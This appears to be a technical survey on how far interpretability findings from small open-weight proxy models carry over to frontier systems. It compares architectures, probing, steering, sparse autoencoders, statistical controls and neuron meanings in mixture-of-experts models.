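# Architectural and training differences between open proxy models and frontier systems: which interpretability findings carry over

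## Open proxies, frontier systems and the differences between them

Interpretability researchers try to explain a language model's behaviour from the numbers it computes between its input and its output. They need the model's weights (its learned parameters) to record these values, change some of them and run the model again. The developers of most leading models sell access but keep the weights private, so most published interpretability results come from models that anyone can download, which are usually much smaller.

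An open proxy is an open-weight model that researchers study in place of a frontier system. A closed frontier system is a leading model whose developer publishes neither the weights nor, in most cases, the architecture. Open-weight frontier-class models fall between the two. Anyone can download them, but they have hundreds of billions of parameters or more and many of the features of leading systems. Here, a gap is a feature of architecture or training that the target model has and the proxy lacks. Whether a finding holds in the target depends on which gaps exist and whether the finding relied on anything they change.

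### The transformer layer and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers or modified transformers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), the model turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, and a stack of layers updates that vector. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between positions. For the token at position $i$, an attention head computes a query $q_i$, compares it with the key $k_j$ of every token up to and including $i$, turns the comparisons into weights and takes a weighted sum of the value vectors $v_j$:

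$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h})},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j$$

This is softmax attention, where $d_h$ is the dimension of the head's query and key vectors. The feed-forward part processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons.

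Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so that with $F_l$ standing for one attention or feed-forward part,

$$x_{l+1}=x_l+F_l(x_l)$$

The running sum $x$ at each token position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies it by a final matrix to get a score for every possible next token. Much interpretability work relies on this additive form. Researchers can calculate how much one head contributed to a token's score, and a vector added by an early layer stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

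### Probes, steering vectors, patching and sparse autoencoders

Many findings take the form "this model represents concept $C$ as a direction", where a direction is a vector in activation space that stands for a concept or behaviour. Researchers look for directions because single neurons are often hard to interpret. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so one neuron responds to several unrelated things.

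A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept in a model's activations. To build one for truthfulness, a researcher runs the model on statements labelled true or false, records the residual stream $x$ at some layer, and fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$ predicts the label, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. High accuracy on held-out statements shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

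Steering is a crude test of whether a model uses a direction. The researcher takes a direction $v$, often the difference between the mean activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, and adds $\alpha v$ to the residual stream while the model generates text. If refusals appear or disappear as $\alpha$ changes, the direction has some causal influence on refusal. The size of $\alpha$ needs care, because a large enough push in almost any direction will ruin the output.

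Activation patching finds where in a model a computation happens. For example, a researcher runs the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and stores the activations, then runs "The Colosseum is in the city of" with one activation replaced by its stored counterpart, and measures how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Repeating this over layers, heads and positions shows which components matter. A set of components that together produce a behaviour is called a circuit. Inspecting attention weights can't replace this intervention, because attention patterns alone do not reliably identify the algorithm a model implements, as Singh (2026) notes in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a survey of attention mechanisms.

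A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition without labels. It is a small separate network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In its basic form,

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat{x}=W_d f+b_d$$

and training minimises $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction; the second pushes most entries of $f$ to zero. Each column of $W_d$ is then a feature, a direction that researchers try to name by looking at the texts on which it is active. Whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct stays unexplained. The dictionary also belongs to the model and layer whose activations it learned from, so a new target model normally needs new SAEs.

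### The usual proxies and why researchers use them

Researchers still use GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, because its smallest version has only 12 layers and about 124 million parameters, and its circuits have been studied for years. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, is a family of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All were trained on the same data in the same order, with 154 saved checkpoints each, so Pythia is the natural choice for studying how a feature develops during training. Google's Gemma 2 came with a public library of SAEs covering every layer of its 2B and 9B versions. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B is a common default for probing and steering. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 ranges from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and matters for reasoning research because DeepSeek distilled the reasoning of its R1 model into smaller Qwen2.5 models.

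Open proxies are attractive for practical reasons. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 8B takes about 16 gigabytes and fits on one graphics processor. A student can patch every attention head at every position overnight and check the result against earlier work on the same weights. By contrast, *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch post for Moonshot AI's 2.8-trillion-parameter model of the same name, recommends deploying the model on 64 or more accelerators.

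All of these proxies are dense (every parameter in every layer is used for every token) and take only text. Their attention mechanisms vary more. Gemma 2 alternates between layers that attend to the whole context and layers that attend only to the last 4,096 tokens, so some proxies share more features with frontier systems than others do.

### Five gaps

The most obvious difference is mixture of experts (MoE). An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Most neurons therefore play no part in processing a given token, and the model has a routing step that a dense proxy lacks.

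Models also differ in their attention layers. The softmax formula above compares every pair of tokens, so the computation grows with the square of the context length, and developers have looked for more efficient layers. Some restrict a layer to a window of recent tokens, or compress the stored keys and values. Others build hybrid models, which use linear attention in most layers and softmax attention in the rest. Linear attention compresses earlier tokens into a fixed-size state.

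Context length also differs. Interpretability experiments mostly use prompts of a few dozen to a few thousand tokens, while several frontier systems accept about a million. A probe or attention head that works on a short prompt has to work among far more competing tokens in a long one.

Many frontier systems learn from images and text together, so the same residual stream carries both. This is usually called "early fusion", but Raschka (2026) notes in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* that the term is ambiguous. It can mean that pre-training includes image tokens from the start, or only that the model receives image tokens alongside text tokens as input. The first meaning matters more for interpretability, because pre-training on images from the start could change how the model represents concepts.

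The last difference is heavy reinforcement learning. Developers reward a model's own attempts at mathematics, programming and multi-step tasks, and the model learns to write long reasoning before it answers. This training can leave the architecture unchanged, but it changes the weights and the kind of text that takes up most of the model's computation.

### The gaps in current open-weight models

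The table compares two proxies with six open-weight models that have frontier features. The DeepSeek row comes from DeepSeek-AI's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and most of the Kimi row comes from Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. For GLM-5, made by the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), the architecture comes from Raschka, and the context length and training details come from LeMagIT's *LLM : la concurrence chinoise gagne du terrain*. The other rows come from the developers' model cards and reports. The active count covers only the experts that the router selects, so it excludes "shared" experts, which process every token.

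| Model | Total / active parameters | Experts per MoE layer | Attention | Inputs | Context (tokens) | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (2024) | 9B / 9B | none | softmax, alternating 4,096-token window and full range | text | 8,192 | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 8B / 8B | none | softmax, full range in every layer | text | 128,000 | none |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, August 2025) | 117B / 5B | 128, 4 active | softmax, alternating 128-token window and full range | text | 131,072 | reinforcement learning |
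| Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | 675B / 41B | 128, 4 active; 1 shared | softmax over compressed keys and values | text, images | 256,000 | none in the instruct release |
| GLM-5 (February 2026) | 744B / 40B | 256, 8 active; 1 shared | softmax over compressed keys and values, on selected tokens only | text | 205,000 | reinforcement learning |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (Alibaba, February 2026) | 397B / 17B | 512, 10 active; 1 shared | hybrid, 3 linear layers to 1 softmax layer | text, images, video | 262,144 | reinforcement learning |
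| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6T / 49B | 384, 6 active; 1 shared | softmax over two strengths of compression, plus a 128-token window | text | 1 million | reinforcement learning of specialists, then distillation into one model |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2.8T / 104B | 896, 16 active; 2 shared | hybrid, 69 linear and 24 softmax layers | text, images, video | 1,048,576 | reinforcement learning |

Some of these families have newer models. Moonshot AI has published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The company describes it as an upgraded K3 with much more computing power spent on post-training (the stages after pre-training), according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and the parameter counts in Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* match K3's. If the two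 models do share a base, comparing them could help show what extra post-training changes. However, Metro Libre also reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training, which could also explain some differences. Zhipu has released GLM-5.2, which City News Service's *China's AI Labs Are Betting the Future Is Open* (2026) lists at 744 billion parameters, the same as GLM-5. Alibaba has previewed a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8, according to Entrepreneur's *China Just Released Two AI Models That Claim to Rival OpenAI*, and Brand and Lambert (2026) list a DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*. The table includes gpt-oss-120b, which is at or below the lower edge of "frontier-class" by size, because it is OpenAI's own design.

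All six models are sparse MoE models. The share of routed experts active in a layer ranges from 1.6% in DeepSeek-V4-Pro to about 3% in gpt-oss, Mistral Large 3 and GLM-5. The models have little else in common, and having one feature doesn't mean a model has the others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the longest reasoning budgets and a million-token context, but DeepSeek's model card lists text as its only modality. Mistral Large 3 takes images and has no reasoning training.

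In the Kimi family, these differences appeared one after another. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a text-only, one-trillion-parameter MoE model with a reinforcement-learning stage. Six months later, Kimi K2.5 kept nearly the same architecture and, as Raschka recounts, added joint pre-training on about 15 trillion mixed image and text tokens. K3 then replaced most of the softmax attention layers with linear attention layers. Testing a finding on each model in turn could help show which difference broke it.

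The entries for reasoning training obscure some cases that are hard to classify. DeepSeek-V4 could be called both a reinforcement-learned reasoning model, whose long reasoning came from rewarding its own attempts, and a distilled reasoning model, which imitates a stronger one. DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks. It then trained the released model to match those specialists on text that the released model itself generated. This step entirely replaced the mixed reinforcement-learning stage used for V4's predecessor.

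The same weights also run in three modes, from no visible reasoning to maximum effort, so a researcher can compare activations with and without reasoning in one model. This comparison isn't possible in Kimi K3, because its reasoning is always on. K3 is also designed to receive all of its earlier reasoning at each turn of a conversation, and Moonshot AI warns that its output may become highly unstable otherwise. An experiment that gives K3 multi-turn prompts without that reasoning, in the style of work on GPT-2, may be studying the model outside its normal operating conditions.

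### When the residual stream is no longer one vector

The two newest models in the table also change something that sits outside the five gaps and underneath most of the tools. Probes, steering vectors and SAEs usually assume one residual vector per position at each layer. DeepSeek-V4 keeps four. Its state $X_l$ is a matrix with four rows of 7,168 numbers each (in the Pro version), and the update is

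$$X_{l+1}=B_lX_l+C_l\,F_l(A_lX_l)$$

where $A_l$ mixes the four rows into the single vector that the layer takes as input, $C_l$ distributes the layer's output over the rows, and $B_l$ remixes the rows. All three vary with the input. DeepSeek constrains $B_l$ to non-negative entries with every row and every column summing to one, which keeps the signal from blowing up over many layers.

That constraint has a convenient consequence. Write $s_l$ for the sum of the four rows. Since the columns of $B_l$ sum to one (very nearly, as DeepSeek computes $B_l$ by a fixed 20 rounds of normalisation), the remixing leaves $s_l$ unchanged, and

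$$s_{l+1}\approx s_l+c_l\,F_l(A_lX_l)$$

with $c_l$ the sum of the entries of $C_l$. So DeepSeek-V4 still contains a quantity that accumulates like an ordinary residual stream, up to a scale factor that varies with the input. But no layer receives $s_l$ as such; each gets its own mixture $A_lX_l$. A researcher who brings a probe over from Llama has to choose between $s_l$, the layer input and all 28,672 numbers, and the choice may affect the answer. For steering it certainly does: a vector added to the layer input reaches that one layer directly, while a vector added to the rows of $X_l$ also persists in the stream.

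According to Moonshot AI, Kimi K3's "Attention Residuals" selectively retrieve representations from earlier layers, whereas an ordinary transformer accumulates them uniformly. An early layer's contribution can therefore be weighted differently in different later layers, so researchers would need to rewrite the simple sum they use to attribute parts of an output to individual heads before applying it to K3.

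### What the developers of closed systems disclose

No such table is possible for closed frontier systems. City News Service describes OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models as largely proprietary and mainly available through programming interfaces. It adds that Meta, long the American exception with its open Llama models, moved to the closed Muse Spark in April 2026. Outsiders learn about the internals of closed models from the developers' reports and model cards, which vary a good deal.

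Google has disclosed the most. Its first Gemini report, in 2023, described transformers trained jointly on text, images, audio and video, and mentioned multi-query attention, in which heads share their keys and values. The Gemini 1.5 report (2024) described Gemini 1.5 Pro as a sparse MoE transformer. The Gemini 2.5 report and the Gemini 3 Pro model card, both from 2025, repeated that description and also reported native support for images and audio, contexts of about a million tokens, and reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning. None of these documents gives the number of parameters or experts, or the mix of attention types by layer.

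OpenAI stopped publishing such details with GPT-4. In its 2023 technical report, it described a transformer that accepts images and text but withheld the architecture and model size, citing competition and safety. OpenAI was more open about one part of training when it introduced o1 in 2024, attributing the model's reasoning to large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's system cards outline the training data and cover evaluations and safeguards at length, but do not describe the layers.

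The evidence that frontier systems have each of these features therefore differs by feature. Developers describe long contexts and image input in their product documentation, and anyone with an account can check them. Image input doesn't show when images entered training. Google describes joint training, but the other developers have said little about this. The developers confirm in general terms that they use reinforcement learning, without giving amounts or recipes. Google documents MoE layers for Gemini, but their use in GPT and Claude is inferred. That inference looks fairly safe because all six of the larger models in the table use MoE layers, including OpenAI's own, and any developer could use them to save computation.

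Attention is the hardest part of a closed system's architecture to infer. Open-weight developers face the same constraints but combine attention windows, compression, token selection and linear attention layers in different ways, so their choices reveal little about what a particular closed system uses. A claim that a finding fails in "frontier attention" needs evidence from a named open-weight model.

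## Working out what a finding depends on

Judging whether a finding will carry over starts with writing down what sort of claim it makes. For instance, Kimi K3's MoE layers are a serious problem for a claim about one neuron, but a much smaller one for a claim about the residual stream, which exists at every token.

### Four kinds of finding

A direction finding is a claim that a concept can be read or steered along one vector, as when adding a vector makes a model refuse harmless requests. A component finding is a claim about what a single part does, such as a head that attends to the previous token. A circuit finding is a claim that several parts compute something together. A method finding is a claim about a tool, such as that SAEs recover real features or that patching locates a computation.

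| Kind | What it assumes of the model | Gaps that can break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | One vector per position; the concept is roughly linear in it; the prompts that defined the direction resemble those it will meet | Long contexts, images and reinforcement learning, which change the inputs or the representation. MoE and new attention layers can also change what later layers do with a steering vector |
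| Component | The part exists, runs on the relevant tokens and has activity that a researcher can record | MoE (a neuron computes nothing unless the router picks its expert); linear attention (no stored weights over past tokens to inspect); the other three can change the part's job |
| Circuit | All of the above for every part, plus stable connections between them while the researcher patches one | All five. In an MoE model a patch can change the router's choices, so that different experts run afterwards |
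| Method | The tool's own mathematical conditions, and data like the data it was built on | Depends on the tool: linear attention for attention maps; images, long contexts and long reasoning for an SAE trained on short text |

Findings about directions require the fewest assumptions about a model, and findings about circuits require the most. Circuit findings can also be incomplete even for the model in which they were found. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, a survey of these techniques, Naseem (2026) notes that automated circuit discovery may miss circuits spread over many parts of a model.

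Findings about methods need the most care, because a tool usually keeps producing output after its assumptions fail. For example, an SAE trained on short web pages will still return a list of active features for a 200,000-token reasoning transcript.

### Three questions in "does it transfer?"

Someone who asks whether a finding transfers may want to know any of three things:

- whether refitting the method in the target finds the concept again;
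- whether the concept sits in the corresponding place, such as the same relative depth;
- whether intervening on it has the same effect on behaviour.

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) argues that two mechanisms must at least share a function to count as the same. They may also match in position, timing in training, relations to other parts and geometry. Trott then looked for previous-token heads in Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds each. The heads formed at about the same time in every model, after roughly 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. Their layer varied, even among copies of Pythia-14M that differed only in random seed. So the finding that Pythia has a previous-token head carries over to a retrained copy, but the head's layer may not. Trott measured only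 where the heads attended and did not test their effect on predictions.

Testing at only one depth can mislead in larger models too. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) studied 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They read the refusal direction halfway through the layers in ten of the models, but in Qwen2.5-72B the model's own direction worked only at three-quarters depth. Testing only the midpoint would have wrongly suggested that Qwen2.5-72B had no usable refusal direction.

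Intervention results should be considered separately. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, trained probes on one model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly, then applied them to other models. The probes were right 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the subspace that carried this information changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers, and they conclude that the models encode correctness but barely use it. They may be right, but such a small change is hard to interpret because networks often have several routes to the same answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistics, points out that ablations can fail because other parts of the network compensate.

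Armstrong and colleagues have a better measure for the third question, because it uses the target's own tool as the yardstick. They fitted a linear map from one model's residual stream to another's on unlabelled prompts, carried a direction through the map, and computed the share of the native effect that it recovered:

$$R=\frac{E_{\text{carried}}-E_0}{E_{\text{native}}-E_0}$$

$E_0$ is the result with no intervention (or, for a direction that scores answers, the model's ordinary score). The refusal direction recovered 54% with a map fitted on ordinary questions. Adding just 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the fitting data raised this to 102%, while random directions recovered at most 1%. A direction for picking correct answers went from 16% to 88% on a set of science questions. The first map's fitting data already included 600 questions from that set, but without candidate answers,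 and the direction scores a question together with an answer.

The apparent difference between models therefore came mostly from the data used to fit the map. All 11 models are dense and text-only, so the study can't show that directions carry over to models with MoE layers or joint training on images. It also tested only three linear tools, and no SAE features or circuits, so its scope is narrower than its title suggests. Still, it gives a strong reason to check the fitting data before attributing a difference to architecture.

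### Why one failed transfer does not reveal its cause

If we treat each of the five gaps as either present or absent, there are $2^5=32$ possible combinations. An idealised proxy has none of the gaps, and Kimi K3 has all five. Suppose a finding holds in the proxy but fails in K3. If we also assume for simplicity that each gap either breaks the finding by itself or is harmless, the set of harmful gaps could be any of the 31 non-empty combinations, and any of them would produce the failure the researcher saw.

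If the finding also fails in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has every gap except images, the researcher can rule out only one of the 31 explanations, that images alone were responsible. A success there would be far more informative because it would rule out the other four gaps and leave images as the only explanation for the failure in K3.

Two gaps that are harmless separately may still cause a finding to fail when combined. For example, a head may work on long contexts under softmax attention but not in a hybrid model. Separating such interactions could require testing many of the 32 combinations. Models also differ in size, training data and tokeniser, and DeepSeek-V4 has its four-row residual stream, so even if the finding held in DeepSeek-V4, that wouldn't prove that images caused the failure in K3.

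### Ranking the evidence

A matched comparison between two models that differ in one feature is the best evidence on whether that difference breaks a finding, because little else could explain a change in the result. The models are usually small, because training both is expensive, and each needs to be trained with several seeds. Trott's heads moved between layers when only the seed changed, so a head that moves between one dense model and one MoE model is no evidence about MoE.

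The next step is to test the finding in an open-weight frontier-class model. This shows directly whether the finding holds in that model, so a reader who cares only about that model should run this test first. If the finding fails, the test gives little evidence about which architectural or training difference caused the failure.

A developer's report on a closed system is weaker evidence, even if it covers the system in question. Outsiders can't rerun the experiment, and the developer has often withheld the architecture, so they can't tell how the system differed from open models.

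Analogy is the weakest evidence that a finding carries over. For example, mixture-of-experts layers still write to the residual stream, so it is sensible to guess that directions found in dense models carry over to mixture-of-experts models, and worth running the experiment to check.

### Why a finding must beat a control

Even the best-placed test is worthless if it would also have succeeded on a model with nothing in it to find. The critique's title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" activity because they had not corrected for testing thousands of locations. In the critique's version, a probe on the activations of BERT, an older language model, predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance even though the model's weights were random.

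In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the features scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained models, so a good score isn't safe evidence that a model learned the feature in training. Similarity between models isn't safe evidence of learning either, because on the index Usama and Chang used, untrained models resembled each other more (0.864) than trained ones did (0.612).

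In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. They trained SAEs on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Llama 3 8B, using 500 million tokens for each SAE. Alongside each ordinary SAE, they trained three restricted versions. The frozen-decoder version has random feature directions that never change. The frozen-encoder version has fixed random encoder weights, so which inputs activate a feature is largely random. The soft-frozen-decoder version can adjust its feature directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

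The ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 on automated interpretability, where one language model describes a feature and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it. The baselines scored 0.87. If the usual scores measured learned features, the gap should have been much larger. The table gives three other scores for one SAE design at the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probing here means identifying a concept from a single feature. Causal editing means swapping features so that, for example, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak.

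| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, which is a little generous to the baselines. Their headline figures use the best baseline for each score, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every score. Across layers and models, the trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, with three seeds each.

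The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach about 0.6 with some unrelated feature. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine near 0.02, so the constraint leaves room for a good deal of learning. The fully frozen versions are cleaner controls, and they do clearly worse on reconstruction and editing. But a dictionary of random directions comes within 0.03 of a trained one on probing, which is evidence against probing as a test of SAEs.

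A second experiment used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. With realistic feature frequencies, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance, yet three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%, but its advantage over the others did not carry over from this artificial proxy to real activations.

A high interpretability score for an SAE trained on Kimi K3 therefore wouldn't establish that SAEs work there. A researcher would need to compare the SAEs' margins over frozen baselines in the proxy and in K3. Other controls need even less compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends shuffled labels, randomising one block of layers, and random rotations of the activations, and 20 control runs are enough to get a p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold. The control has to suit the claim,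 though. Rotation doesn't affect a linear probe refitted afterwards, so it is useful only for claims about particular neurons or a fixed direction.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher trains a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones in a dense 8B proxy, using 2,000 labelled statements. The probe reads the residual stream at the last token, halfway through the layers, and scores 0.95 on 1,000 held-out statements, half of them true. The researcher then refits the probe on the same statements at the same relative depth in a frontier-class MoE model, where it scores 0.80.

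Sampling error can't explain the difference. The standard error of the lower score is $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/1000}\approx0.013$, and the drop is 0.15. The remaining checks change one thing at a time and keep each improvement:

| Check in the target | Invented score | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the training labels | 0.50 | The test data isn't leaking answers |
| Randomise the model's weights | 0.62 | The target's real margin is 0.18, not 0.30 |
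| Try every layer, choosing on separate statements | 0.87 at 70% depth | Part of the drop came from looking in the wrong place |
| Add 10,000 labelled statements | 0.89 | The target's longer vectors needed slightly more data |
| Use the target's chat format and read after its reasoning | 0.94 | The original prompts were unlike its normal inputs |

The remaining 0.01 is within sampling error. The concept was present all along, though the need to read it after the reasoning may well result from reinforcement learning.

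If the score had stayed at 0.80, the researcher could have tried a small nonlinear probe. A jump to 0.94 would suggest that the concept is present but no longer lies along one direction, provided the nonlinear probe didn't improve just as much on random weights. The researcher can also test some gaps by changing the input. Padding the statements with unrelated text tests the effect of context length, and switching the reasoning off, in a model that allows it, tests the effect of the reasoning text. If the drop persists on short, plain prompts, the remaining possible causes are the MoE layers, the attention layers and the changes that training made to the weights, and the researcher needs a second model to separate them.

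Even a value of 0.94 is evidence only about refitting. To test whether the target model uses the direction, the researcher has to steer with it and compare the effect with that of random and unrelated vectors of the same length, since unrelated vectors sometimes have an equally strong effect.

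## Mixture-of-experts models: what neurons and experts represent

Researchers established superposition in dense models. It may work differently in mixture-of-experts models, where most neurons are idle on any given token.

### How the layer works

For each token, the layer receives a vector $x$ from the residual stream. A router, usually one matrix with a row for each expert, turns $x$ into $N$ scores, one per expert. The layer keeps the $N_A$ highest scores and converts them to positive weights $g_i$. Every other expert gets $g_i=0$ and doesn't run. The layer's output is the weighted sum

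$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

which it adds to the residual stream. In most current models, each expert $E_i$ computes

$$h=\mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x,\qquad E_i(x)=W_{\text{down}}h$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and $\mathrm{Swish}(z)=z\,\sigma(z)$. The entries of $h$ are the expert's neurons.

Routing sparsity is the fraction of experts that run for each token, $N_A/N$, so a lower value means sparser routing. Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x7B runs 2 of its 8 experts for each token, a value of 0.25. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of 128, or about 0.06.

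### Superposition in toy models

In a dense layer, a neuron reserved for a rare concept uses as much computation as one that is often active. Superposition avoids this waste by letting rare concepts share neurons. An MoE layer needs superposition less, because a reserved neuron uses no computation when the router doesn't select its expert. Concepts that the router sends to different experts also don't have to share neurons.

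Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this idea on toy models. Each model receives a list of independent features, most of them zero, compresses it into fewer dimensions and tries to reconstruct it. In the main comparison, a dense model compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions, while the MoE models divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense model stored the most features per dimension. As the number of experts increased, this figure fell towards one, the point at which there is no superposition.

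Part of that difference arises because the MoE models stored fewer features. The dense model reconstructed its input better at every level of feature sparsity, although the MoE models came closer as the number of experts grew. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute this trend to sparser routing, but in this comparison routing sparsity stayed between 0.2 and 0.25, and only the number and size of the experts changed.

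In dense toy models, a small change in how rare or important a feature is can cause a phase change, where the feature abruptly switches between being ignored, sharing a dimension and having its own. Toy MoE models with two or three experts showed no such sharp boundaries. These experiments used only two or three features, and because they kept the active size fixed, each added expert also gave the model more total parameters. The results are still a reason not to use dense toy models to predict which features share dimensions in an MoE model.

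Chaudhari and colleagues use "more monosemantic" to mean that a model's features interfere less with one another. Features can be perfectly separate and still not line up with individual neurons, in which case each neuron responds to several of them. The toy result therefore doesn't show whether single neurons have single meanings.

### Single neurons in real models

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested neurons directly in six MoE and six dense models. They used 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 kinds of LaTeX markup such as superscripts, 20 code elements such as loops, and 10 properties of text such as capital letters.

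Their tool was the $k$-sparse probe, which can use only $k$ neurons. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept, and computed for each neuron $j$

$$a_j=\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j\mid\text{concept}]-\mathbb{E}[h_j\mid\text{no concept}]\,\bigr|$$

They kept the $k$ neurons with the largest $a_j$, fitted the classifier on three quarters of the tokens and measured its F1 score on the rest. F1 penalises both false alarms and misses, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. One neuron is enough to detect the concept if the classifier does well at $k=1$, but the concept is spread across neurons if the classifier needs 32.

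They fitted probes in every layer of the dense models and in every expert of every layer of the MoE models, and reported the best result for each concept. The MoE models scored higher in all four groups of concepts. The gap was largest at $k=1$, where the MoE models often scored close to 1 and the dense models scored poorly.

OLMoE-1B-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, has 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion per token. It scored higher than the same institute's dense OLMo-7B, which uses all 7 billion, so a larger total size can't explain the result. But the institute trained the two models on different data, so the comparison is only roughly matched. Scores also rose with sparser routing. Mixtral, the least sparse of the six, scored higher than its dense counterparts but clearly lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B.

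Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing pushes neurons towards single meanings. A high score at $k=1$ doesn't quite show that a neuron has only one meaning, because a second, rare meaning would hardly lower the score.

### The size of the search

The larger problem is that the MoE models had many more chances to produce a good score. The table is calculated from the layer and expert counts that Herbst and colleagues list. A candidate is one layer of a dense model or one expert in one layer of an MoE model. The last column assumes the router spreads tokens evenly.

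| Model | Routing sparsity | Candidates per concept | Neurons searched | Tokens per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | dense | 32 | 0.35 million | 5,000 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.125 | 1,024 | 1.0 million | 625 |
| Qwen3-4B | dense | 36 | 0.35 million | 5,000 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.25 | 256 | 3.7 million | 1,250 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.06 | 6,144 | 4.7 million | 313 |

If every probe in both Qwen models had a true accuracy of 0.8, the best of Qwen3-4B's 36 probes, each tested on about 1,250 tokens, would score about 0.82 by chance. The best of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 6,144 probes, each tested on about 78 tokens, would score about 0.95. Real probes differ in accuracy, so the actual bias is probably smaller, but it still favours the MoE model. The bias also grows as routing gets sparser, because sparser models usually have more experts and send fewer tokens to each. Chance could therefore produce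 some of the trend from Mixtral to Qwen3-30B-A3B as well.

The router also affects the test data, because Herbst and colleagues kept only the tokens it had sent to the expert under test. This is reasonable in that the expert's neurons don't run on other tokens, but it makes the task easier. A comma neuron in an expert is tested only on the commas that reach it, rather than on every comma in the sample as it would be in a dense model.

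Filtering can also skew the balance between examples and non-examples, which affects F1. If a fraction $p$ of the tokens are examples, a classifier that labels every token as an example scores $2p/(1+p)$, which is 0.67 when $p=0.5$ and 0.95 when $p=0.9$. An expert that receives mostly punctuation could therefore score 0.95 on punctuation with a neuron that can't distinguish it from other tokens, and choosing the best-scoring expert would favour such cases.

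The paper reports no control for the larger search and no rebalancing after the filter. Adding both would need only more runs of the same models:

- Fit the probes on one set of tokens, choose the best expert on another and report its score on a third.
- Give every probe the same number of tokens, half of them examples.
- Repeat the search on random subsets of OLMoE's experts that contain no more neurons than OLMo-7B.
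- Give OLMo-7B a pretend router, which sorts the vectors entering each layer into 64 clusters and assigns each token to the nearest eight, and then probe each cluster separately.

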